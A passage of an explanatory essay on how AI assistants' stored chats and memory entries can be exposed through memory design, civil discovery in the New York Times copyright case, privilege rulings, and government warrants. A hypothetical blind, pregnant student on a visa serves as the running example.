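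Xu and colleagues built an alternative called FENCE, in which users decide once, by category. All 15 categories start out protected, and users untick those the assistant may remember. When a conversation touches a protected category, the system keeps the whole conversation out of memory, shows which category triggered this, and deletes the chat after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise. Robin could untick health, which covers her blindness, but keep protection for intimate and reproductive matters, which cover her pregnancy. Claude has a single setting for sensitive topics, so she could not treat the two differently there.

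Twelve of the 15 testers found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand than the ordinary settings, and ten trusted it more. It did not clearly reduce mental effort, and an hour-long test of a mock-up can't show how people would find it after a year. FENCE also keeps too much out of memory. The best of the four models the researchers tried as detectors, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 94% of the cases human labellers had marked, but about a third of its detections were false alarms. If Robin mentioned her blindness and her pregnancy in the same chat, FENCE would keep both out of memory. Testers suggested removing only the sensitive part, which seems better for long conversations.

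Asking users about each identity attribute is a fairly light burden, because people have few of them. Robin would answer five questions in several months, and her answers about her blindness and her age would hold for years. Asking about every preference and project would be too much. The objections that Taheri and colleagues heard were to a control on every message.

### Showing where an entry came from

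Even a complete memory page would not show Robin which entries repeat her words and which are guesses. Zannettou's team had a model rate how well users' messages supported each entry. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got an entry saying they liked Nirvana. Some of the 9% may have been based on uploaded files that the rating model could not see. Two researchers who checked 50 of the ratings agreed with the model about 94% of the time, so a company could label entries automatically with few mistakes.

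*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, recommends that memory pages separate what users said from what the system concluded. Taheri and colleagues go further and propose that the assistant show users each disability it infers, so they can confirm, correct or discard it. They also suggest that the assistant tell users when a stored fact has shaped an answer, and let them mark the fact "not here" or "not anymore" in a single action. They offer this idea tentatively because only one participant had asked for such a notice.

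Labeling a memory "inferred" helps correct a mistake only if the user reads the label, and few users will visit the page that shows it. That hardly matters for a taste in music, but a wrong guess about religion or sexual orientation could stay in memory for years. It is safer to save identity attributes only when the user has stated them, and to use the labels to let users check that the system follows this rule.

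### Letting entries expire

Users don't have to monitor memories that expire automatically. When Taheri and colleagues raised the idea of memory that expires after a chosen period, one participant called it "categorized memory time limits" and suggested adding a one-year maximum and a button to delete everything. Two other participants also cared most about who could access the information or how long it was kept. Zaman and Hoque's examples of memory recording short illnesses as lasting traits also suggest that expiry would be useful.

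How long an entry should last depends on the attribute. An entry on Robin's pregnancy could expire on her due date, and one on her visa, if the assistant kept it at all, on the day the visa runs out. The entry on her blindness needs no end date, and deleting it every year would make her repeat herself, which memory is supposed to prevent. Users still need to be able to delete entries themselves, because an expiry date can come too late, as it would after a miscarriage.

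In ChatGPT, an expiry date on the entry alone would not be enough. While Robin's old chats remain, the system that writes the summary can read them again and restore the fact. The date would have to apply to everything that draws on the chats, or the chats would have to expire too.

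## Lawsuits, preservation orders and chat logs as evidence

Deletion and expiry dates protect a user only until a court demands the record. In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other side and from outsiders. An opponent could demand Robin's chats and memory entries from her, or send the company a subpoena, a demand for records that a court can enforce. Someone she has never met could also sue the company and ask for the chats of millions of users, including hers.

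### When the user is in the lawsuit

Suppose Robin and her baby's father go to court over custody. His lawyer can ask her for any relevant record she can obtain, including her chats and the page that lists what the assistant remembers. The page is much more convenient for the lawyer than the chats, because it lists her blindness and her visa together. He might argue that her blindness affects how she looks after the child, and that her visa affects whether she will stay in the country.

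Robin can object that an entry is irrelevant to custody. If the assistant stores facts as separate entries, she can hand over one and withhold another. A written summary like ChatGPT's combines the facts, so she would have to black out parts of sentences.

Robin may also have to explain statements she never made. Zannettou's team found that ChatGPT sometimes saves entries that users' messages don't support. If the assistant had noted that Robin can't cook safely, she would need the chat log to show that she had only asked for a recipe without frying. In other cases, an entry could help her. If an assistant recommended a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, the entry "the user is pregnant" would be good evidence that the system had this information and recommended the medicine anyway.

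Once Robin expects the custody case, she would have to keep the relevant entries in her account and switch off their expiry dates. People in US litigation have to keep relevant evidence and suspend any routine that would destroy it. In federal court, a judge who finds that someone deleted electronic records to keep them from the other side may presume that the records were unfavourable to that person. State courts, which decide custody, have their own penalties.

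### A subpoena to the company

The father's lawyer could also request records from OpenAI, which published its rules for civil requests in April (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts requests from two California courts, and a lawyer elsewhere must first have a California court adopt the request. The request should specify the kinds of record and the period, and identify the account, for example by email address, because a name or phone number may not be enough.

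Two of the rules help Robin. OpenAI promises to notify the user before it discloses anything, "where legally possible and appropriate", which would give her time to ask a judge to block the request. It may also object if the user's opponent in a lawsuit requests records without first trying to get them from the user. That keeps the argument about relevance between Robin and the father, who both know the case. For users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, the lawyer has to serve OpenAI's Irish company under Irish law and the rules for cross-border cases.

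OpenAI's page refers to "user data" in general and has no separate rule for memory, but memory entries fit its conditions rather well. OpenAI may reject a request for all of Robin's conversations as too broad, but a request for her saved memories covers a small, definite category.

### The copyright case against OpenAI

Users have far less say when the lawsuit is between other people. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats the articles to users. Any evidence of repetition is in the chat logs, which the court papers call output logs.

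In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order that OpenAI keep all of these logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages discovery in the case, refused "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had still not said that it would do so without an order, and the publishers had told Wang that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025), a preservation order dated 13 May, then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", whether a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

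According to the objection that OpenAI (2025) filed in June, the preservation order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, as well as the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. OpenAI normally removes deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep both. OpenAI maintained that it does not control the logs of its enterprise customers.

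Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete those chats, so that the remaining logs would understate the copying. OpenAI replied that nobody had produced evidence of this. It already kept tens of billions of chats that the publishers could sample, and it argued that they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Wang thought it was too early to weigh the order's burden against its benefit. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand and called Wang's concern a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Wang had refused, on procedural grounds, to let a ChatGPT user join the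 case to object.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under terms that the two sides negotiated and the court approved in October. News Plaintiffs and OpenAI's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving the logs of certain listed accounts. If Robin had deleted a chat about her pregnancy in June 2025, OpenAI would still have had to keep it in October if she had typed it in Ohio, but could have deleted it if she had typed it in Dublin.

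### Twenty million chats

The publishers then asked OpenAI for 120 million of the preserved logs, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, stripped of identifying details, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025 the court ordered it to produce all 20 million (Wang, 2025). Judge Wang refused to reconsider, remarking that OpenAI had either changed its mind about producing the logs or never meant to produce them, and that "neither bode well".

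The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reported that OpenAI argued 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. Wang answered that chats without any copied text also matter, because they are relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. If nearly everyone uses ChatGPT for something other than reading the news, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT does not replace newspapers.

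Stein affirmed her ruling on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He relied on three safeguards: the reduction from billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein found that case different because callers do not know about a wiretap, whereas users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome form of discovery, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

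Although the sample was a small share of all chats, a heavy user had a substantial chance of appearing in it. If the pool held 20 billion chats, each had a one in a thousand chance of selection, and someone with 700 chats had about an even chance of having at least one selected. Users whose chats were selected got no notice and had no way to object. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* records the same complaint.

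In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers said 78 million of these belonged to a collection that OpenAI had assembled and stripped of identifying details by June 2023, for an internal study of how often its models repeat copyrighted text. If a company has cut the link between a copied chat and the user's account, it may be unable to find the copy when the user deletes the original.

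### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million chats in the 20-million-chat sample as a result. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already done so. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs show substantial repetition of their work. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs had based the motion on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

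The motion still appears to be undecided. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, described the wider case in early November as awaiting summary judgment, a ruling that can settle issues without a trial.

Someone who deleted a chat in July 2025 can't tell whether OpenAI still has it, because OpenAI told the court it was preserving such chats and the publishers allege it kept deleting them. The publishers also complain about billions of chats from before the order that users had deleted or had told ChatGPT not to keep. If a court penalises a company for honouring those choices, other companies that expect lawsuits will have a reason to keep more chats.

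### Handing records to lawyers and making them public

The 20 million chats went to the publishers' lawyers and experts under the protective order and did not become public. A chat can become public if one side files it with the court to support an argument, because US courts presume that the public may read what judges rely on. Anyone who wants a filing sealed from the public has to justify it.

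OpenAI recently failed to keep a user's chat logs sealed in a case about a mass shooting. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had banned the shooter's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not alert the police. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a federal court in California to keep the logs sealed.

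*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations from the public. She held that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access, and that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate when the press had already published much of the material. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making explosives and other weapons, and set the rest for release on 8 December.

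OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge found the reference vague and noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI had also cited the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that stops communications services from disclosing the contents of their users' messages, but she ruled that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI would likely have difficulty showing this because Congress wrote the act for companies that carry or store people's messages, such as email providers, and an assistant's provider also writes the replies.

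One district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the finding of "not shown" leaves room for a better argument. Courts have generally read the act to bar parties in civil cases from subpoenaing the contents of emails from a provider. If it does not cover assistants, Robin's chats have less protection from the father's lawyer than her email does. That gap would also affect what the government can demand.

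Corley declined the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to the shooter, who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A memory system might store facts like age and mental health. When a lawsuit is about how an assistant treated a person with a certain attribute, that attribute is likely to become part of the public record.

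### Whether chats with an assistant are privileged

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court if they were made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine does the same for material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. In early 2026, judges began to decide whether either applies to conversations with an AI assistant.

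The best-known ruling is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, the target of a securities fraud investigation, had a lawyer but used Claude on his own initiative to analyse his legal position. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home under a warrant. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them. According to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026), the judge and the parties had found no earlier case on the question. Heppner later sent the results to his lawyer, but material that is not privileged does not become so when a client passes it on.

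The outcome might have been different if a lawyer had been involved from the start. Rakoff suggested that Claude might then have resembled a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this passage as an invitation to lawyers. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including whether a non-public tool or a provider with a different privacy policy would change the answer. It also contrasts the ruling with *Warner*, a civil case in Michigan in which a court protected a party's use of ChatGPT as her work product because she had no lawyer and was preparing her own case.

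Commentators disagree about *Heppner*. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the legal help people can get from AI. They argue that under it, a defendant who used an AI translator could lose the privilege. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, published by the NDNY-FCBA, a bar association in northern New York, defends the ruling on the grounds that typing secrets into a chatbot discloses them to another party, which ordinarily gives up the privilege.

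Altman wants a new legal privilege for conversations with AI, and argued on X in June 2025 that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. People do confide in assistants, and those who can't afford a professional may have nobody else to ask. But lawyers and doctors have enforceable duties of confidence, and AI companies have no equivalent. A broad privilege could also hide evidence of what an assistant did. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the families need the chats to argue that OpenAI was negligent. A privilege that belonged to the user, who could waive it, would be safer than one that the company could invoke.

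Even a generous privilege would only partly protect identity attributes. Robin mentioned her blindness to get a chart described, not to get legal or medical advice, so a rule modelled on attorney-client and doctor-patient privilege would not cover that conversation. Privilege also protects communications, not the facts in them, so the father's lawyer could still ask Robin about her visa under oath if it was relevant. The privilege would protect her from a lawyer who searches her account for facts he did not know to ask about.

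### Whether the orders reach memory entries

None of the orders in the copyright case mentions memory entries. Wang referred to "output log data", and OpenAI's objection describes the data at issue as users' prompts and ChatGPT's outputs. Most of the period the publishers asked about was also before ChatGPT had memory. Corley's ruling also concerned chat logs.

Memory entries can still get into the logs indirectly. If Robin's assistant remembers that she is blind, it may begin a reply about train times with "Since you use a screen reader". The log of that chat reveals her disability, although she did not mention it there. Without memory, a random sample of logs would reveal it only if the sample included a chat in which she had stated it. The added exposure lasts even after she deletes the entry, because the old replies remain.

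Nothing in the judges' reasoning would exempt memory if a party asked for it. Stein gave weight to OpenAI's keeping chats in the normal course of business, and it keeps memory entries in the same way. His other point, that users disclosed the information voluntarily, applies to an attribute Robin stated, such as her blindness, but not to a religion the system guessed from the recipes she shared. An order modelled on Wang's would also cover entries that users were trying to delete, and would override any expiry date the company had set.

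### What is left when the names are gone

The judges accepted the production of 20 million chats partly because OpenAI would remove identifying details first. The publishers did not need to know who the users were, because they wanted to see what ChatGPT had written. In a custody dispute or a negligence claim, the chats matter because of who the user is, so the identifying details would stay in.

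Removing details is also difficult, because a company that redacts heavily enough to hide everyone may have to try again with fewer redactions. The publishers say that OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool to which OpenAI had added extra layers. Wang put this at over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". In January, OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions.

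The difficulty is more basic for memory, because an identity entry usually contains no name to remove. The table shows what a tool that replaces names, places and dates would do to a message from Robin and to several possible entries.

| Text | After the tool has run | What a reader still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Message: "I'm Robin, I'm blind, and my exam in Brookfield is on 9 May" | "I'm [name], I'm blind, and my exam in [place] is on [date]" | A blind student wrote it |
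| Identity entry: "The user is blind" | Unchanged | The user is blind |
| Summary: "A blind, pregnant 23-year-old on a student visa" | Unchanged | Enough to pick out one person on many campuses |
| Instruction entry: "Describe images in words" | Unchanged | Little |

An entry such as "the user is blind" could describe millions of people, so it does Robin no harm once the company has detached it from her account and her other entries. But anyone who knows Robin would recognise her from the full set of entries in the summary, and could then read whatever else came with it. To prevent that, a company would have to separate the entries from one another or remove the attributes, and an identity entry would be empty without its attributes. The instruction entry could go to the lawyers as it is, because it reveals little about her even with her name attached.

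## Government access to stored conversations and memories

Police, prosecutors and intelligence agencies have stronger powers than the father's lawyer in Robin's custody case, who could only ask for records and argue that they mattered. These agencies can go straight to the company for records, sometimes without a judge's approval, and Robin may not find out until later.

The main US law here is again the Stored Communications Act, which regulates both what a government can demand and what a company may disclose. Judge Corley held in the Tumbler Ridge case that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. However, Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a Homeland Security agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, though she says the agent may have reused a template.

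### Which instrument reaches which data

The table combines US law with the rules for government requests that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January.

| Instrument | Does a judge approve it first? | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually not | Account details, such as name, address, login times, internet addresses and means of payment |
| Court order | Yes, if specific facts show that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other account records, but not conversations |
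| Search warrant | Yes, on probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Conversations and files |
| Emergency request | No | Whatever the company considers necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
| National security letter | No | Limited details of who the user is |
| Foreign intelligence order | Yes, by a special court that sits in secret | Conversations and account details |

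With a subpoena, investigators would learn who Robin is and when she logs in, but not normally that she is blind or pregnant. To learn that, they would need a content request, which is a demand for what a user wrote or received.

OpenAI requires a warrant for content, which is stricter than the Stored Communications Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government can get some content without a warrant, including messages stored for more than 180 days. A subpoena or court order is enough if the government notifies the user, and it can delay the notice. Pell and Salgado propose requiring a warrant for all content in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026). In practice, companies have insisted on warrants since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires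 one for email. xAI's policy is vaguer. It requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", according to Pfefferkorn.

Investigators can also require a company to preserve an account while they apply for a warrant. They don't need a judge's approval, and the requirement lasts 90 days, which they can extend once for another 90. If Robin deleted her pregnancy entry during that time, the company would have to keep a copy.

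Providers do not have to comply with emergency requests. An exception in the U.S. Code (2010) lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI asks the agency to explain why there is no time to get a warrant. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to one of ten such requests.

Intelligence agencies normally need an individual order, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was a large exception that let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an order for each person. Because Robin is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, agencies could target her when she went home for the summer, though not while she was in her campus library. They could also search what they had already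 collected to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, including Robin when she returned.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force continue until they expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), lawmakers and congressional aides have indicated that the secret court approved a year of surveillance in March. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats were trying to renew the power in November.

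### Whether a memory entry counts as content

Neither the act nor the companies' policies mention memory. OpenAI lists text or files that go into or come out of its services as examples of content, and names, email addresses, payment details and transaction history as examples of non-content. A memory entry such as "the user is blind" is much more like the content examples.

The legal argument supports the same conclusion. The act protects information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Pfefferkorn argues that this covers prompts and the model's replies, because courts have long treated the words people type into a search engine or a web form as content. A note that restates Robin's message contains its substance, so it should have the same protection. The act also mentions material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sends, which fits a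 memory entry fairly well.

That last provision, though, covers only data that the company holds solely to provide storage or processing, and only if the company is not authorised to access the contents for any other service. A provider that also uses chats to train models or choose advertisements might not qualify. If no other part of the act applied, Robin's protection would depend on the Constitution and the company's own policy.

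Inferred attributes are the hardest to classify. Suppose the system guessed from Robin's recipes that she is Muslim. A prosecutor could argue that the guess is the company's own record about a customer, like a marketing category, and that a court order is enough to get it. The better argument is that the guess is content, because it came entirely from what she wrote and reveals its meaning. No court appears to have ruled on this. A company could settle the question for its own users by writing in its policy that memory entries, stated or inferred, are content.

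Memory entries are meant to last, so most useful ones will be more than 180 days old, and the act's text is weakest for entries that old. Entries can also undermine the time limits in a warrant. OpenAI requires investigators to specify the period they want, so a warrant for April should produce April's chats. But a memory summary that existed in April may describe things Robin said in the previous two years. Unless the judge deals with memory separately, the summary could give investigators facts from outside the period.

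### Users served from Ireland

Irish police need an order authorised by a judge to get any data on the European users whom OpenAI serves through its Irish company, including the account details that a US agency can get by subpoena. Agencies in other countries, including the US, generally have to go through diplomatic channels or a treaty between governments. OpenAI's policy allows some direct disclosure to foreign agencies where Irish, EU and human rights law permit it, and the emergency exception also applies. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that providers will also face foreign demands under the EU's new e-Evidence rules.

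Robin would get this protection during a term in Dublin only if OpenAI counted her as living there. The policy also doesn't bind US judges, who could still order OpenAI, as an American company, to produce data it controls. Since 2018 the act has let a provider ask the judge to withdraw an order that conflicts with foreign law. But this applies only if the customer lives outside the United States and is not a US citizen or resident, and the foreign country has signed a data agreement with the US.

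### How many requests the companies receive

Government requests to OpenAI are rising fast from a low level. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic's reports for early and late 2025.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
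| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests it received, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic complied with both of its content requests, which covered eight accounts, and with seven of its 20 other requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts.

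OpenAI and Anthropic have to report national security demands separately and in wide ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for late 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. Each company may have received no such demands, or more of them than all its content requests in the same period.

The average user's risk of having content requested in an ordinary criminal investigation is tiny. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 800 million. The 146 content requests in the first half of 2026 would then be one for every 5.5 million weekly users, or fewer if the number of users has grown since. Over ten years at the same rate, the risk would be about one in 270,000.

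The average is a poor guide to any one person's risk, because investigators don't choose accounts at random. OpenAI's figures don't give users' countries, but if nearly all the requests concerned Americans, and Americans made up a sixth of users, their rate would be about six times the average. The difference could be far larger for a small group. A hundred extra requests in half a year would raise the overall rate only to one per 3.3 million users, but if each concerned a different member of the same community of 10,000 people, 1% of that community would have been the subject of a request.

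### What investigators have asked for so far

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The suspect had told an undercover agent about two prompts to ChatGPT and its replies. In one prompt, the suspect had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents did not know the suspect's name, so they got a warrant for data on the account that had received those replies.

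*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave the government a spreadsheet in response to the warrant, and that the government arrested a suspect. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because ChatGPT's long, unusual replies were unlikely to match an innocent person's account. The prompts were harmless and unrelated to the crime, but they were enough to find the user.

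The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI's Grok. Warrants can stay sealed, as this one has, so any list of public cases is bound to be incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes investigators using chatbot histories in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism. In the vandalism case, the suspect gave police the passcode to a phone, and they read the ChatGPT conversations on it without needing the company's help. Anyone holding Robin's unlocked phone could open the memory page in the same way.

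None of those cases was about immigration status, gender transition or reproductive care, but officials have sought such information from other companies and institutions. Homeland Security used WhatsApp data in an immigration-related investigation in 2025, according to Pfefferkorn. In July of that year, the US Justice Department announced more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provide gender-transition care to minors. A federal judge in Boston blocked the subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital that September. In 2022, police in Nebraska got a warrant for Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills.

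These cases show that officials want such facts and will seek them from whoever holds them, but not that officials have yet looked in an assistant's memory. An assistant is a likely place to look because people ask it questions they used to ask a search engine, and it can keep the answers together.

### *Chatrie* and data that companies hold

Until 2026 it was unclear how far the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects data people leave with companies. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give to someone else. Taken literally, the doctrine would let the government read, without a warrant, nearly everything Robin has typed into an assistant. In *Carpenter* (2018), the court refused to apply it to a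 week of phone location records.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had served Google with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google's Location History had recorded Okello Chatrie's phone in the area. The government argued that Chatrie had given Google the data by turning on an optional feature, and that two hours of it revealed little. The court rejected both arguments by six votes to three and held that obtaining the data was a search, which generally requires a warrant.

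Much of the reasoning also applies to an assistant's memory. Justice Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal that the user consults and can edit, and to emails, documents and calendars that people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Users can also read and correct ChatGPT's memory page. The majority refused to decide feature by feature what is protected, so it should not matter much that Robin could have turned memory off.

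The government's best reply is that Robin mentioned her blindness so that the assistant would act on it. The court found that Chatrie, by contrast, had "not truly shared" his location, because Google received it only as a by-product of his using his phone. The government could also cite *Heppner* and the copyright case, where the judges treated users as having disclosed their chats to the company.

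That reply would apply equally to location data, which people want Google to use to give directions, and the court still protected it. Kagan wrote that people don't share private information simply by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". A later court will therefore probably require a warrant for chats and memory entries. But lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* warned that a court might find less privacy where outside plug-ins or several layers of AI agents can see the data.

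ZwillGen stresses that the ruling restricts the police, not companies. If the Stored Communications Act does not cover assistants, a provider could choose to hand over Robin's entries without a warrant, if its own promises and other privacy laws allowed it.

*Chatrie* also left open whether the geofence warrant itself was lawful. This matters for memory because investigators may ask for everyone who fits a description, as they did with phones near the bank. State courts disagree on whether police need a warrant for similar searches that seek everyone who typed certain words into a search engine. Colorado's highest court required one in 2023, but Pennsylvania's did not in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

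Memory would make it easier to search for users by attribute. To find pregnant users in the chat logs, a company would have to search billions of messages and separate those users from nurses, novelists and worried friends. Memory entries would already record which users are pregnant. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts, which should exclude a demand for every user with a certain entry, but the company can change its policy.

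Google's experience suggests how fast government demand for stored data can grow. It received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, after which it could no longer answer these warrants. An assistant's provider could likewise prevent itself from reading stored memories by keeping them on users' devices or encrypting them with keys it does not hold.

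### When the law changes after the fact is stored

A stored fact that is harmless today may be dangerous under a later government. A user decides whether to store it based on the laws she knows, but the record stays on file under future laws she cannot predict. Congress can widen surveillance, a state can make a lawful act criminal, and an agency can start enforcing a rule it used to ignore. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, let state bans take effect within weeks. An app that had recorded someone's pregnancy for convenience then held possible evidence.

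Defenders of storage can point out that the law also changes in users' favour. *Chatrie* strengthened the protection of data that people had stored years earlier, and Section 702 lapsed in the same month. The Constitution bars criminal punishment for an act that was legal at the time. Defenders would add that investigators need a judge's approval to obtain the content of conversations, that OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users of government requests unless the law or an emergency prevents it, and that the companies refuse some requests.

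These safeguards limit how the government gets a record, not what it may use the record for. If a state criminalizes an act, a judge who finds probable cause that someone committed it will grant the warrant. The ban on retroactive punishment doesn't cover a status that continues, such as being in the country without permission, and it doesn't stop the government from using an old record to help prove a later act.

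Notifying users of a government demand protects them less than it appears to. A judge can forbid the company to tell the user, and OpenAI then waits until the order expires to give notice, after it has handed over the data. If Robin does hear in advance, she can challenge the demand in court, but she can't safely delete the entry, because a preservation request may already require the company to keep it and destroying evidence can be a crime.

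The argument from government access is stronger for some stored facts than for others. It is hard to imagine a law under which the government would search an assistant's memories of Robin to learn that she is blind. The government already knows about her student visa because it issued it. What she might tell an assistant about the visa is more sensitive, such as that she has dropped a course or worked off campus. The warrant rule helps protect her here, since many visa violations are civil matters and a criminal search warrant requires evidence of a crime. For someone who entered the country without permission, a stored record of their immigration status could reveal something the government does not know.

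Pregnancy is an intermediate case. Most state abortion bans punish whoever provides the abortion, not the patient, but a memory entry from March recording a pregnancy could still become evidence against a doctor or a friend. If Robin keeps all her chats, a warrant would reveal the pregnancy even without the entry. The entry matters most if she deletes her chats but forgets about the memory page, because it may then be the only record a warrant could reach.

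## Leaks, advertising and the sale of user data

Facts about Robin can also reach other people without a warrant or subpoena. The assistant may mention them in an email it writes for her, someone else may get into her account, the provider may use them to choose advertisements, and a company that buys the provider may acquire them. A thief or a buyer usually gets the chat logs too, so memory adds little exposure in those cases. It can add much more when the assistant writes an email, because the recipient sees only what the assistant wrote, and without memory the assistant might not have had the fact.

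### Facts that leave their setting

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. It defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, Robin's midwife ought to know that Robin is pregnant, but her landlord has no good reason to know, even though neither is a stranger.

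Long-term memory strains these norms because its purpose is to carry facts from one conversation to another. If Robin mentions her pregnancy while asking about nausea, that fact may be in the model's context when she later asks for a letter about her lease.

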